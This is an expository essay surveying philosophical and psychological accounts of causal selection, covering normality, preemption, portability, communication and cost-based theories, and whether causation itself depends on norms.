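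He calls the resulting conflict the "challenge of purpose". A single concept can have several purposes, and a change that makes it better for one may make it worse for another. For example, counting Billy's throw as a cause would help people who want to prevent breakages but hinder retributivists.

Hitchcock and Knobe cannot easily adopt the retributive explanation. They treat blaming people as a way of getting them to change, which is close to Schlick's view. On that view, there is no more reason to distinguish the two assassins than to distinguish the two stones. To adopt the retributive explanation, they would have to accept that the concept of cause also serves a purpose unrelated to changing anything.

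Retribution can't be the whole explanation either, because people make the same distinction where nobody deserves anything. If two rocks roll down a hill towards a fence and the first one flattens it, people will say the first rock did the damage. A retributivist could reply that we developed the concept for people and then extended it to rocks, but that claim would need its own evidence.

### Three concepts instead of one

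If different purposes call for different concepts, we could use more than one. In *Three Concepts of Actual Causation*, Fischer (2021) had already proposed dividing actual causation according to what somebody would need to do to prevent the outcome, using examples that involve a trainee assassin and her supervisor.

| Concept | The outcome depends on the factor... | To prevent the outcome | Example |
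|---|---|---|---|
| Total | with no other changes | stop that factor | The trainee shoots the victim and nobody else is there |
| Path-changing | if certain other factors stay as they were | stop that factor, then the backup that this sets off | The trainee shoots, and the supervisor would have shot if she had not |
| Contributing | if certain other factors are different | stop enough of the active factors | Both shoot at once, and either bullet would have killed |

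Every total cause is also a path-changing cause, and every path-changing cause is also a contributing cause, so the last two rows describe only causes that do not meet a stricter definition.

The differences matter in practice. If eight members of an eleven-person board vote against a policy, each of the eight is a contributing cause of its defeat. Persuading one of them to switch would not change the outcome, but persuading three would give the policy a majority. Acting on a path-changing cause alone can do harm. If a fuse blows every time someone switches on a faulty toaster, the fuse seems to be what stops them making toast, but bypassing it would start a fire.

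Fischer also uses the three concepts to show that Hitchcock and Knobe's account leaves out useful information. A gang leader and his henchman shoot an enemy at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. The henchman shoots only because the leader does. Stopping the leader would therefore save the enemy, but stopping the henchman would not, which makes the leader a total cause and the henchman only a contributing one. Normality doesn't distinguish them, because normally neither man shoots, and adding either shot to that situation would result in the enemy's death.

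But none of the three concepts includes Billy's throw, because even the most permissive, contributing causation, keeps the path condition. Suzy's throw is a path-changing cause, which suggests that stopping her would create a new threat, but Billy's stone was already coming. Fischer acknowledges in the dissertation that, for someone who wants to intervene, the case is more like two assassins shooting at once. So several concepts can meet the challenge of purpose only if one of them counts preempted factors such as Billy's throw, as a concept with the weaker path condition would. People could then use that concept for prevention and keep the ordinary one for deciding who did what.

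### Are preemption and selection separate?

So far the objection assumes that one account should explain both why people name Suzy and why they name the spark. Woodward thinks these are different kinds of judgement. People who name the spark accept that the oxygen was relevant too, whereas people who name Suzy don't think that Billy's throw was relevant at all.

If Woodward is right, how often Suzy and Billy throw stones should make no difference to judgements about preemption. He reports that forthcoming work by Patricia Cheng and colleagues, which used simulated collisions, found no effect of how often each potential cause occurred. Ratings were at the top of the scale for the cause that got there first and at zero for the one it preempted. In experiments on selection, by contrast, frequency changes the ratings, and typically neither factor receives the highest or lowest possible score.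 Woodward expects broken rules to make no difference to preemption either, so that Suzy would be the cause even if she had permission to throw and Billy did not. He cites no experiment on this.

These results are a problem for the normality account as Fischer reads it. Suppose Billy throws stones at bottles every day and Suzy never does. In the normal version, Billy throws and Suzy doesn't, so the bottle's breaking depends on Billy, and adding Suzy's throw changes nothing. On this account, Billy would be the cause and Suzy would not. Icard and colleagues' formula has a similar difficulty if we treat the two throws as factors that are each enough to break the bottle. Billy's throw would score close to 1, while people rate a preempted cause at zero.

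Woodward also discusses a study by Henne and colleagues in which somebody wins a bet if either of two basketball players scores a three-pointer. One scores early in the game and the other near the end, and participants say that the early basket won the bet. He argues that this is not selection, because the second basket could make no difference after the first. That is true, but winning the bet did not depend on the first basket either, because the second would have won it if the first player had missed. To distinguish the two baskets, we have to look at what had already happened when each player scored, which is the kind of information the path condition uses.

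If preemption and selection are separate, people may judge causes in two stages, first deciding which factors actually helped to produce the outcome and then ranking those factors by normality. Fischer's objection concerns only the first stage. Hitchcock and Knobe could give up on explaining why Billy's throw doesn't count as a cause and still argue that it is useful to rank the spark above the oxygen.

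That would be a considerable retreat, however, because Hitchcock and Knobe began by asking why anyone who already knew the six equations for the poisoning would care that Assassin, and not Backup, caused the death. An argument about how people rank causes can't explain this, because Backup isn't one of the causes being ranked. It would explain why people favour some causes over others, but not why they have a concept that excludes preempted factors.

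The two stages may also overlap. In the antidote story, normality seems to affect whether people count the antidote as a cause at all, not just how highly they rank it. The collision experiments varied how often things happened, so they don't show whether normality matters in cases like that one, where the threat never arose.

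## Could selection serve another purpose?

Picking out the match rather than the dry leaves might be useful even to people who don't want to change anything. It could help them predict other fires, for example, or answer a neighbour who asks what happened. If several purposes would lead people to favour the match, that preference doesn't show which purpose makes selection worthwhile. To find out, we need cases where different purposes would lead people to pick different causes.

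### Causes that carry over to other places

In *Portable Causal Dependence*, Hitchcock (2012) proposed that a central function of claims about actual causation is to highlight patterns of dependence that are "portable", meaning they carry over to new situations. A lit match, for example, would start a fire in most forests, because most have something dry to burn, whereas dry leaves start one only where somebody happens to drop a match. Hitchcock describes how he and the psychologist Tania Lombrozo arrived at the idea of portability independently.

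In *Causal–explanatory pluralism*, Lombrozo (2010) calls her version the "exportable dependence theory". She tested whether people think a cause must be physically connected to its effect. Suppose a gunman fires at someone, a bodyguard runs to block the bullet, and a bystander accidentally trips the bodyguard. The victim's death depends on both the gunman and the bystander, but only the gunman is physically connected to it. Lombrozo found that people judged causes mainly by dependence when they thought about events in terms of goals or functions, but also considered physical connections when they thought in terms of mechanisms.

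Portability could explain this difference. Someone with a goal will often find another way to reach it if the first is blocked, so the outcome would probably depend on them in other circumstances too. Accidents don't adapt in this way, so people have more reason to look at how an accident produced its effect. But these experiments were about goals and physical connections, so they don't explain why people favour abnormal factors.

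The correlation model that Quillien and Lucas used for games with urns does address normality. In its original version, from 2020, it was a way of measuring portability:

1. Imagine many situations, each as often as it would normally occur.
2. In each one, change the factor and see whether the outcome changes.
3. Average the results, then multiply by the factor's standard deviation divided by the outcome's. (The standard deviation measures how much something varies.)

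If nothing else influences both the factor and the outcome, the result is simply the correlation between them. For two independent factors, let *p* be the probability of the one we are scoring and *q* the probability of the other. The score is then

- √(*q*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *pq*)) if the outcome needs both factors
- √(*p*(1 − *q*) / (*p* + *q* − *pq*)) if either is enough.

The table applies these formulas to the fire and the two fatal diseases discussed earlier.

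| Factor | Probability | Structure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 0.1 | Both needed | 0.94 |
| Dry leaves | 0.9 | Both needed | 0.10 |
| Disease D1 | 0.3 | Either enough | 0.97 |
| Disease D2 | 0.02 | Either enough | 0.21 |

The model therefore scores the rare factor higher when both are needed and the common one higher when either is enough, in line with people's judgements. In Joe's casino game, when either ball could win, the green ball's score falls as blue becomes more likely. This matches the small effect that Icard and colleagues' formula does not predict.

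Across the hundred combinations in the casino game, the model's scores correlated with people's average ratings at 0.87 when Joe needed both balls and 0.47 when he needed only one. The correlations for Icard and colleagues' formula were 0.73 and 0.64. A second version of the model adjusts the green ball's score according to how strong a cause the blue ball is. Its correlation was 0.89 when Joe needed both balls, the highest of any model compared, and 0.64 when he needed one, the same as the formula's. That improvement fits Hitchcock and Knobe's suggestion that people treat possible causes as rivals.

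Choosing causes for portability and choosing them for intervention usually give the same result, because a factor that makes a difference in many situations is generally worth changing. Lightning is an exception, since people name it as a cause of forest fires although nobody can prevent it. Portability explains this better, because knowing that lightning sets dry forests alight helps people predict fires in other forests.

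They also disagree about the version of the two-switch game where a loss needed both switches but changing the common blue one was slightly better. The correlation model gives the rare orange switch the higher score, 0.87 against 0.22. But the two switches were too nearly equal as targets for people's answers to be a good test.

It is hard to decide which new situations portability should cover. Woodward points out that we often value causal knowledge because it holds however common the cause is. A poison is just as deadly in a town where people rarely swallow it as in one where they often do. If people want knowledge that applies wherever they go, including places where matches are common and dry leaves rare, it is unclear why they should favour the factor that happens to be rare at home. Portability supports selection by normality only if the new situations resemble the old one in how often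 things happen. The intervention account needs the same assumption. Portability is therefore better seen as a broader version of Hitchcock and Knobe's idea than as a rival. It adds that what people learn from one fire can help them predict the next as well as prevent it.

The correlation model doesn't solve the problem of preemption, though. It gives Billy's stone some credit for breaking the bottle, because in some of the imagined situations his throw would have made the difference.

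### Which disease was it?

Suppose a patient has symptoms that either of two diseases would produce, and the doctor doesn't know which disease it is. If 30% of people have the first disease, 2% have the second and nobody has both, the doctor should attribute the symptoms to the first, which causes them in about 94% of such cases (0.30/0.32). Woodward describes an account, which he credits to the psychologist Patricia Cheng, in which people select causes as if they were solving this kind of problem.

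This fits disjunctive structures well. People favour the more common of two sufficient causes, and Icard and colleagues' formula gives each one a score equal to its probability. If the causes don't always produce the effect, the formula multiplies each cause's probability by its chance of producing the effect, as a good diagnostician would. For example, if the common disease produced the symptoms in only 5% of the people who had it, 1.5% of the population would have symptoms from the common disease and 2% from the rare one, so the rare disease would be the better guess.

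Oddly, participants in the experiments would have to answer as if they didn't know that both causes were present, although they do. Woodward thinks this is no stranger than the intervention account, on which people also answer a question about one event by thinking about others.

The account is harder to apply when an outcome needs both factors. It makes no sense to ask whether the match or the leaves started the fire if neither could have done so alone. Woodward suggests that people might instead ask what would explain there being no fire. This question is disjunctive, because either a missing match or missing leaves would be enough. If a match is present 10% of the time and leaves 90%, then on evenings without a fire the match is missing about 99% of the time and the leaves about 11%. People would therefore pick the missing match to explain the absence of a fire, and so pick the match as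 the cause when there is a fire.

This requires two extra steps, and there is evidence against the first. Asking why the ball in Gerstenberg and Icard's animations didn't go through the gate when both others were blocked is like asking why there was no fire. Attribution predicts that people would choose the ball that usually got stopped, but they had no preference. It also predicts the opposite of people's judgments about John's loss in the game with purple and yellow balls. Woodward says forthcoming work by Cheng will include experiments supporting the account, but the account would have to explain these results.

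The blocked balls also help distinguish intervention from attribution as purposes of selection. If people wanted the same outcome again, their indifference would be consistent with intervention but still not with attribution.

Attribution competes more directly with Hitchcock and Knobe's view than the other alternatives to intervention do. On their view, selecting a cause is useful even when you know everything that contributed to the outcome. If people select causes to make a diagnosis, selection is most useful when they don't know what was present. Someone who has already found both diseases in a patient, and still selects one as the cause, would be applying a good habit where it isn't needed, except as practice for the next patient.

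### What a neighbour needs to know

People often name a cause because someone has asked why something happened. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) argue in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* that a good answer helps the listener do better at whatever they are trying to do. On their account, "because" means only that one thing was a cause of another, in a sense that treats all causes alike, and selectivity comes from the speaker's choice of which cause to mention.

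In their main example, a thatched house burns down during a drought, and Bob asks Alice why. Bob knows about the thatch and the drought but not whether either can cause fires. His own roof is thatched, and he is wondering whether to replace it. He thinks four explanations are equally likely, and the table shows how good each choice would be for him under each explanation.

| What it takes for a house to catch fire | Replace the roof | Keep the roof |
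|---|---|---|
| Thatch alone | 0 | −1 |
| Drought alone | 0 | 1 |
| Both together | 0 | −1 |
| Either one | 0 | −1 |

In fact it takes both, as Alice knows. If she says "because the roof was thatched", Bob can rule out that a drought alone is enough, and keeping his roof is then worth −1. If she says "because there was a drought", he can rule out that thatch alone is enough, and keeping the roof is then worth −1/3 on average. Both answers are true and each rules out one possibility, but the first gives him a stronger reason to replace the roof, which is the right decision.

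In the model, Bob is more likely to make the better choice the greater its advantage. At one plausible setting, his chance of replacing the roof is 1/(1 + e^−*a*), where *a* is the advantage of replacing it. That comes to 73% if Alice mentions the thatch and 58% if she mentions the drought. It would be 62% if she said nothing, so mentioning the drought is worse than not answering. (If Bob always chose the option with the better average, he would replace the roof whatever she said.)

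If Bob were instead thinking of moving somewhere with more rain, Alice should mention the drought. She should also take account of what he already knows. If she isn't sure which decision he faces but knows he has already learned that droughts cause fires, it is more useful to mention the thatch.

This clearly conflicts with selection by normality. If nearly every house in the area has a thatched roof and droughts are rare, Hitchcock and Knobe's account implies that people should name the drought as the cause, but Alice will help Bob more by naming the thatch. The game with two switches partly supports the communication account, because people's explanations varied with their teammate's goal and with what she could do.

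The same idea can explain why experts name different causes for one event. Harding and colleagues discuss an old example about a fatal road accident. A doctor attributes the death to bleeding, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake and a town planner to tall bushes at the bend. They argue that the choice of cause depends on who will use the answer. If the doctor had seen the crash and a court asked whether the driver was distracted, describing the victim's injuries would not help.

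#### When the speaker doesn't know what the listener wants

Speakers often don't know what decision a listener faces. For these cases, Harding and colleagues imagine the listener playing a game. The listener chooses one factor, and then a situation comes up at random, with common situations more likely. The listener wins a point if changing the factor would change whether the outcome occurs.

Suppose a fire needs both thatch and drought, droughts occur 60% of the time, and 10% of houses have thatch. Changing the thatch makes a difference only during a drought, so choosing thatch wins 60% of the time. Choosing drought wins 10% of the time, so Alice should mention the thatch. If either were enough for a fire, choosing thatch would win 40% of the time and choosing drought 90%, so she should mention the drought. Both results match the usual effects of normality.

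The game also breaks the tie that arises in the intervention account when somebody only wants to prevent fires, because the listener sometimes has to prevent a fire and sometimes has to start one. This solution works when the speaker doesn't know what the listener will want, but not when the listener is a firefighter.

Here the communication account develops Hitchcock and Knobe's idea by deriving the preference for abnormal factors from their usefulness for changing things. But the chance of winning with thatch depends only on how common droughts are, not on how common thatch is. The game therefore predicts which of two causes a speaker will mention. People also rate a single cause higher when it is rarer, as they did in Joe's game, and to explain this we have to assume that they compare it with the other cause.

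#### What listeners infer

Listeners can also learn from a selective answer about things the speaker didn't mention. In experiments by Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg that Harding and colleagues describe, people could infer from an explanation whether the outcome had needed both of two causes if they knew which one was normal, and could infer which one was normal if they knew whether both were needed. Suppose speakers mention the rare cause 80% of the time when both are needed and 20% of the time when either is enough. If a listener who thinks these two cases equally likely hears the rare cause mentioned, they can be 80% sure that both were needed.

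Hitchcock and Knobe asked what selection adds for someone who already knows the causal structure. These results suggest that selection can also help people who don't know the structure learn it.

This can be useful even when the listener already knows about the cause. In another of Harding and colleagues' examples, Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross. Bob knows his lateness is one reason, but he also forgot Charlie's birthday and wonders whether that is another. Alice has time to mention only one cause, and says "because you were late". Bob can infer that the birthday wasn't a cause, since she would have mentioned it if it had been. He apologises for being late and avoids reminding Charlie about the birthday. Alice's answer is useful because it leaves out the birthday, whether or not Bob's lateness was abnormal.

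The communication account is less convincing when nobody is asking for advice. People also select causes when they watch balls collide, for example. Harding and colleagues suggest that these people are imagining a listener who is playing the simple game. That is possible, but people might equally well have learned to select causes for their own use and then found the habit convenient in conversation.

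### Scurvy, flu and the gene for PKU

Doctors largely agree about the causes of many diseases, which would be surprising if people chose causes as capriciously as Mill thought. Ross (2015) argues in *Causal Control* that doctors pick the factors that give the right kind of control. They compare a living patient who has the disease with a living patient who doesn't. Vitamin C makes the difference between having scurvy and not having it. Removing oxygen would only kill the patient, so oxygen doesn't count as a cause of scurvy even though nobody could have scurvy without it.

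Several factors may still pass this test. People who sleep too little are more likely to catch flu, but doctors say that a virus causes it. Ross gives three reasons:

- **Specific control:** the virus is involved in all or nearly all cases.
- **Probable control:** acting against the virus, for example by vaccination, is much more likely to prevent the disease.
- **Stable control:** this works for many kinds of people in many environments.

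*Causal selection in context* (2025) describes this as one of several proposals that built on C. Kenneth Waters's work. In 2007 Waters argued for selecting causes that can take many states, each with its own effect. A radio's tuning dial is specific in this way, unlike its power switch. Critics have pointed out limits to Waters's proposal, but later writers have kept the idea that features of the causes themselves can justify selecting them.

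Ross's account concerns what causes a disease in general, not why one particular person became ill, so it doesn't directly compete with Hitchcock and Knobe's. It does show how people might select causes by assessing control directly instead of relying on normality. Phenylketonuria (PKU), a disorder that damages the developing nervous system, requires both a rare gene variant and phenylalanine, a normal part of food. Selecting by normality would pick out the gene, while selecting whatever is easiest to change would pick out the diet. Doctors cite both, and Ross's explanation is that the two together give more reliable control than either alone.

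The agreement among doctors is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because they often define diseases by their causes. When researchers found that different combinations of factors produce different cases of Parkinson's disease, some suggested dividing it into several diseases. If doctors define a disease so that every case has the same cause, it isn't surprising that they agree on the cause.

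### What it costs to leave something out

*Cost and Actual Causation* holds that the concept of cause keeps down the costs of intervening. It explains selection as a way to avoid acting on factors that will probably be there anyway. The paper measures the risk of leaving a factor alone as the probability that both the factor will be missing and the outcome will fail, multiplied by the cost of that failure.

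Suppose you want to light a campfire. Failing would cause you 100 units of trouble, and supplying either a match or dry leaves would take 20. If the match is missing 90% of the time, leaving it to chance carries an expected 90 units of trouble, so it's worth bringing one. If the leaves are missing 10% of the time, the expected trouble is only 10 units, so you can leave them to chance. This explains why people select the match as the cause, and it adds a way to compare normality with the trouble of acting, which Hitchcock and Knobe's idea lacked.

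The calculation does not explain why people favour the more common factor as the cause when either factor would be enough. In that case you fail only if both are missing, so the risk of leaving one to chance is the same for each. The calculation covers only how to bring an outcome about, and to explain this preference it would also have to cover how to prevent one.

The proposal also gives a reason to care about the path from a cause to its effect. Such a reason was hard to find in the intervention account for cases of preemption. If you know the chain of events that led from a cause to an outcome, you can work out other causes along it without testing every combination of factors. This could be useful to somebody still learning how things work. But it doesn't help with the case of Assassin and Backup, because anyone who has the six equations for the poisoning has nothing left to learn about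 them.

By the paper's own count, its definition conflicts with intuition in none of its 66 test cases, while one by Brad Weslake conflicts in 27 and Halpern and Hitchcock's conflicts in 9 or 18, depending on whether failures to act can be causes. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the intuitive answer in each case is also the paper's own judgment.

### Who took the pens?

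Most of these alternatives are about how often things happen, so they have trouble explaining why people select rule violations as causes. In the pen story, professors and assistants both take pens regularly, so what the receptionist learns from Professor Smith's action applies no more widely than what she learns from the assistant's. If she found the pens gone and didn't know who had taken them, she would have no reason to suspect a professor rather than an assistant. A colleague who wanted to help her might mention the professor, but only because he is the person she ought to speak to, which is Hitchcock and Knobe's own reason for selecting him.

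A supporter of the correlation model could say that people more readily imagine the professor obeying the rule, and that they adjust the probabilities to match. This might predict the ratings, but it wouldn't show why rating the professor higher is useful, because the model's original justification covers only how often things happen.

*Cost and Actual Causation* tries to treat a broken rule as another kind of cost. In its example, Jack shares a kitchen with a neighbour and owns the two eggs in it. Jack boils one for breakfast, the neighbour boils the other without asking, and Jack has no egg for lunch. People blame the shortage on the neighbour, and the paper suggests they do so because breaking a rule adds to the cost of an action. But a higher cost is normally a reason not to choose an action, so it can't explain why people looking for the least costly way to produce the result would select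 the neighbour's action. Selecting it makes more sense if they want to prevent the shortage, since stopping the neighbour deprives nobody of anything they were entitled to. Hitchcock and Knobe made the same appeal to fairness about the pens.

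## Is selectivity part of the concept of causation?

Selection could be useful without being part of what people mean by "cause". Hitchcock and Knobe make a stronger claim in *Cause and Norm*, where they write that the value of the concept of actual causation "comes precisely from the fact that it is inegalitarian". They find it hard to see how an egalitarian concept could help anyone.

In *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, Jon Bebb and Helen Beebee suggest some uses for a non-selective concept of cause. A court may want to know which harms a defendant's negligence caused before it decides whether she is liable for them. People who judge actions by their consequences also need a way to find out what those consequences were without first deciding who acted wrongly.

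Hitchcock and Knobe could reply that the causal structure already contains this information. But a court trying the poisoning case would still want a short answer about whose poison killed Victim. An egalitarian concept like Lewis's is meant to provide one by excluding preempted factors such as Backup. So an egalitarian concept can be useful, although the concept people actually have may still be selective.

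### Three theses

It helps to separate three claims about selection:

- **Usefulness:** it is useful to single out some of the factors an outcome depended on.
- **Concept:** selectivity belongs to the ordinary concept of cause, so people apply the concept correctly when they deny that the assistant caused the problem with the pens.
- **Metaphysics:** whether one event causes another depends partly on norms.

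Hitchcock and Knobe argue that a selective concept of cause is useful because it picks out suitable targets for intervention. But the usefulness of selection doesn't show that it belongs to the concept. If a driver who is low on petrol asks for the nearest petrol station, a helpful person won't mention one that has closed for the night, even though it is still a petrol station. Similarly, people may leave out a factor because mentioning it wouldn't help, even though it is still a cause.

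A selective concept of causation also would not show that causation itself depends on norms. Whether a village counts as "nearby" depends on whether someone is walking or driving, even though the distance is the same either way. Similarly, "cause" could pick out the relations people care about from among many that hold regardless of what anyone thinks.

Hitchcock and Knobe assume that the concept of causation is selective and argue that its selectivity is useful. They don't need the metaphysical thesis, because they think causal structure contains no norms. Other philosophers include norms in the definition of causing. Alex Kaiserman proposes that one event causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened if a "default" event had replaced the first. In the pen story, the professor's default is to leave the pens alone, which would have prevented the problem, so the professor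 is a cause. The assistant's default is to take a pen, as she did, so replacing her action with the default changes nothing and she is not a cause.

### Jack, the Queen and the dead plant

Jon goes on holiday after his neighbour Jack promises to water his houseplant on Wednesday. Jack forgets and watches television. The Queen, who has never heard of Jon or his plant, also spends the day watching television. The plant dies, but it would have survived if either Jack or the Queen had watered it.

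People tend to say that Jack's failure to water the plant caused its death and that the Queen's did not. Bebb and Beebee use this case to show how selection threatens two popular views. One is that the ordinary concept of cause is egalitarian. The other is that causation is a "natural" relation, like one event coming before another, so whether it holds doesn't depend on anyone's interests.

If people believe what they say about Jack and the Queen, and they are right, then the ordinary concept of causation is not egalitarian. If philosophers are also studying the relation that this concept picks out, then causation is not natural either. Had the Queen made the promise, people would have named her as the cause, even if she and Jack had spent Wednesday exactly as they did.

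Norms about frequency have the same problem, because how usual something is depends on what we compare it with. Jane eats lunch at her desk nine days out of ten. Today she is at a café because she accepted an invitation. Her absence from her desk is unusual for a weekday but usual for a day when she has accepted an invitation.

An egalitarian can reply that people don't believe what they seem to say, or that what they believe is wrong. Bebb and Beebee examine both replies.

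### Is selection only a matter of conversation?

The philosopher Paul Grice observed that listeners expect what they hear to be relevant. A motorist who hears that there is a petrol station down the road will assume it is open. Driver's idea that people avoid calling the assistant a cause because it would sound like an accusation works the same way. Bebb and Beebee extend this idea to the story about the wires. If people generally mention a cause because something was wrong, calling the black wire a cause would suggest it was in the wrong place.

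The wording of many experiments makes this explanation hard to rule out. People asked about "the primary cause" have to be selective, and even "caused" may suggest that there was only one cause. In the experiments with balls and paddles, participants had to choose a single phrase from a list, so they couldn't say that several things would cause the ball to reach the goal.

In *Causation, Norms, and Omissions*, Clarke, Shepherd and colleagues asked instead whether something was "one of the causes". In their story, Greta and Rachel drive towards a junction. Greta has a green light, and Rachel has a red light but isn't paying attention. Neither stops, and they collide. Some of the 587 participants also read that the collision had many causes. Others read this and were also told that the collision would not have occurred if the driver they were about to rate had acted differently.

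The researchers expected these prompts to make people more egalitarian, but neither had a significant effect. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.96 for Rachel and 3.30 for Greta. About 38% of those who rated Greta agreed at least slightly that she was one of the causes, so some people may have an egalitarian concept.

A prompt about physics seemed to work better. Another 81 people read that a physics student had commented on the crash. In Greta's version, the student said that Rachel was legally to blame but that, considering the physics, Greta's driving was also one of the causes. Greta's average rose to 4.62, still well below Rachel's 5.71. But the student had asserted the same sentence that participants then rated, so some of them may have agreed only because the student had said it.

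Bebb and Beebee welcome the wording of these questions but point out that each participant still rated only one driver. They describe an unpublished study by Wesley Buckwalter that gave participants more options. In its scenario, two people log on to a computer, one of them against the rules, and the computer deletes some emails. Buckwalter asked whether this happened because the rule-breaker logged on, because the other person did, or because both did. Over 90% chose "both".

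This contrasts with Reuter and colleagues' story about the office telephones, in which 80% named Zoe alone although "both" was an option. They asked who had caused the outcome, while Buckwalter asked why it had happened. A "who" question may sound like a request for a culprit, so some of the selectivity in these experiments probably comes from the wording of the question.

In 2008, Knobe and Fraser tested the conversational explanation by describing a conversation in which mentioning the person who had broken a norm would have been irrelevant. Participants rated separately what a witness should say and what the witness believed. They thought it appropriate for the witness to name the person who had obeyed the norm, but they were much more inclined to think that the witness believed the norm-breaker was the cause. Bebb and Beebee count this against the egalitarian, though they note that the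 study was very small.

### A test with false memories

More evidence against the conversational explanation comes from failures to act, like Jack's. Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard (2016), in *Cause by Omission and Norm*, first used an invented ball game in which a player fails to warn his teammate about an opponent, who then knocks the teammate out. When the rules let teammates talk, 21 of 29 participants said the player's silence caused this, compared with only 7 of 29 when the rules forbade it.

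Their next story was about a machine that breaks down because nobody oils it. Oiling it is Janet's job. In one version Kate is her backup, and in the other Kate has no such duty. Participants answered a separate question about each woman, so they didn't have to choose between them.

Henne and colleagues then looked for the same effect in people's memories. A new group read a longer version of the story, with a sentence saying that Kate's not putting oil in the machine "allowed" it to break down. Later they saw the sentence without its verb and had to fill it in from memory. The test relies on people's tendency to misremember a word as one that fits the meaning of the whole passage. Because nobody asked the participants for a cause, they had no reason to worry about what their answer would suggest.

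| | Kate is the backup | Kate has no duty |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that Janet's failure caused the breakdown | 95% | 96% |
| Agreed that Kate's failure caused the breakdown | 92% | 21% |
| Remembered "caused" instead of "allowed" | 71% | 48% |

The memory result is hard to explain as politeness or a reluctance to accuse. But almost half of the participants remembered "caused" even when Kate had no duty, many more than the 21% who called her failure a cause when asked. Norms clearly influenced what people remembered, but the test doesn't show that they ruled Kate out as a cause when she was blameless. They may also associate the word "caused" with blame.

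Beebee argued in 2004 that people who call an omission a cause are confusing causing with explaining. To test this, Henne and colleagues gave 148 students puzzles that measure how far people reflect before answering. They expected more reflective students to avoid the confusion, but the puzzle scores made no detectable difference. It also didn't matter whether the question said that Kate's omission "caused" the breakdown or that the machine broke down "because" of it, with average ratings of 10.73 and 10.63 on a scale from 1 to 14. Beebee could take the similar ratings as support, since people who confuse the two ideas would rate them the same.

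Henne and colleagues favour the view that ordinary judgements about omissions track causation itself, because the way people use the word "cause" helps to settle what it refers to. If so, Jack's failure really is a cause and the Queen's is not. But they move quickly from a claim about the concept of causation to a claim about causation itself. The way people use "nearby" also settles what that word means, but it doesn't make distances depend on how people travel.

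### Is selection a bias?

An egalitarian can also argue that people believe what they say but are mistaken. Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer take this view. They accept the mechanism in *Cause and Norm*, agreeing that people find it easier to imagine abnormal events going differently, but they regard the influence of norms on causal judgement as a bias. They compare it to the way people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, which often misleads them.

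Hitchcock and Knobe think the same mechanism shows that people are using the concept competently. Since both sides agree about what happens in people's minds, further experiments on the mechanism won't settle which of them is right. Bebb and Beebee conclude that the bias reply remains viable and expect the evidence to remain inconclusive.

Bebb and Beebee find a similar difficulty in David Rose's work. Rose explains selection by blame when people are involved, and by a tendency to treat nature as an agent when they are not. He found that people's agreement with statements such as "the Earth is alive" affected their causal judgements about non-living things. That tendency looks like a source of error. But Rose also calls the influence of morality defective, and Bebb and Beebee object that his grounds for this are largely the usual reasons for preferring an egalitarian concept.

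An experiment by Samland and Waldmann gives the egalitarian some independent support. Tom's two assistants, Alex and Benni, spray plants with insecticides. Tom has read that the two chemicals may kill plants when used together, so he forbids one of them, but Benni keeps using it. Some plants dry up. One group of participants read that both men had sprayed the plants, and rated Benni as more of a cause. The other group saw a series of slides in which the plants stayed healthy with either chemical alone and dried up with both, and gave the two men about the same rating.

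Both groups judged the same situation, so Bebb and Beebee argue that one group must be wrong. If so, believers in a selective concept have to admit widespread error, just as egalitarians do.

The result may be consistent with the mechanism in *Cause and Norm*. The slides showed participants what happens when either chemical is missing, so they didn't have to imagine it, and both alternatives may have become equally relevant. But the result makes it harder to regard selection as a fixed part of the concept, because a few slides removed the preference without changing the norms.

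### Should causal models include norms?

Blanchard and Schaffer also object to building norms into causal models. Philosophers often introduce norms to distinguish two cases that have the same equations but different causes. Halpern and Hitchcock did this for the case in which someone receives an antidote although nobody has poisoned him. Blanchard and Schaffer reply that when two different cases seem to have the same structure, at least one of the models is probably missing something.

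In the antidote case, we can add a factor for whether the antidote neutralises any poison. The antidote makes a difference only if we imagine that the assassin poisoned the coffee. But the path condition lets us hold fixed that the antidote neutralised nothing, and in that imagined case the victim dies even with the antidote in his cup. The antidote therefore does not count as a cause, and we don't need to decide what is normal.

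Blanchard and Schaffer worry that if theorists can decide which events are defaults, they can get almost any answer they want. Someone also has to decide which norm matters when norms conflict.

But more detailed models won't separate Professor Smith from the assistant, because the two took pens in the same way. Blanchard and Schaffer need the claim about bias to do that. Their approach also still depends partly on people. They hold that a good model should include only possibilities we are willing to take seriously. This may exclude the Queen's watering the plant, but, as Bebb and Beebee point out, what we take seriously is a fact about us.

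### McDonald on real relations

In *Norms in Actual Causation*, Jenn McDonald grants for the sake of argument that people have a selective concept of cause. She then considers two reasons for concluding that causation itself depends on norms, and rejects both.

Philosophers test theories of causation against people's judgements about particular cases. If those judgements vary with norms, it seems that a good theory's verdicts should too. McDonald replies that a theory should also fit people's general beliefs about causation, such as the belief that things would cause one another in roughly the same way if humans had never evolved. A theory that includes norms fits the particular judgements but conflicts with this general belief.

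McDonald proposes causal relativism to satisfy both demands. On this view, one event causes another only relative to a background set of possibilities, which specifies how things could have gone differently. The table shows how this works for the pens.

| Who might have left the pens alone | Is the professor a cause? | Is the assistant a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the professor | Yes | No |
| Only the assistant | No | Yes |
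| Either of them | Yes | Yes |

In everyday judgements, people use a "normal" set, in which whatever broke a norm goes differently and whatever obeyed the norms stays the same. In the pen example, this set is the top row, where the professor takes no pen, the assistant takes one, and the receptionist has no problem, so the professor is a cause.

In this set the assistant could not have done anything else, so her action can't make a difference. If someone insists that we must at least imagine her leaving the pens alone, McDonald suggests starting from the normal version of the morning, as Menzies did. The assistant is still not a cause under this approach.

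On this account, norms determine which row people use, but each row records a fact about the world. It is equally a fact that the assistant is a cause relative to the middle row, but people ignore this because it seldom interests them.

The proposal resembles contrastivism, the view that causal claims compare what happened with a particular alternative. Suppose 20 milligrams of a poison are fatal and Assassin uses 25. Giving 25 milligrams instead of none caused the death, but giving 25 instead of 20 did not. Both claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. Bebb and Beebee object that contrastivism can't explain the pen story, where both people have the same alternative, not taking a pen. McDonald's version can explain it, because the background also determines which of the two might have acted differently.

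According to causal relativism, the Queen's failure to water the plant is a cause of its death relative to a set in which she might have watered it, so there is no answer to whether she caused the death until we choose a set. McDonald keeps the belief that causal relations don't depend on people, but she gives up the equally natural belief that one event either caused another or didn't.

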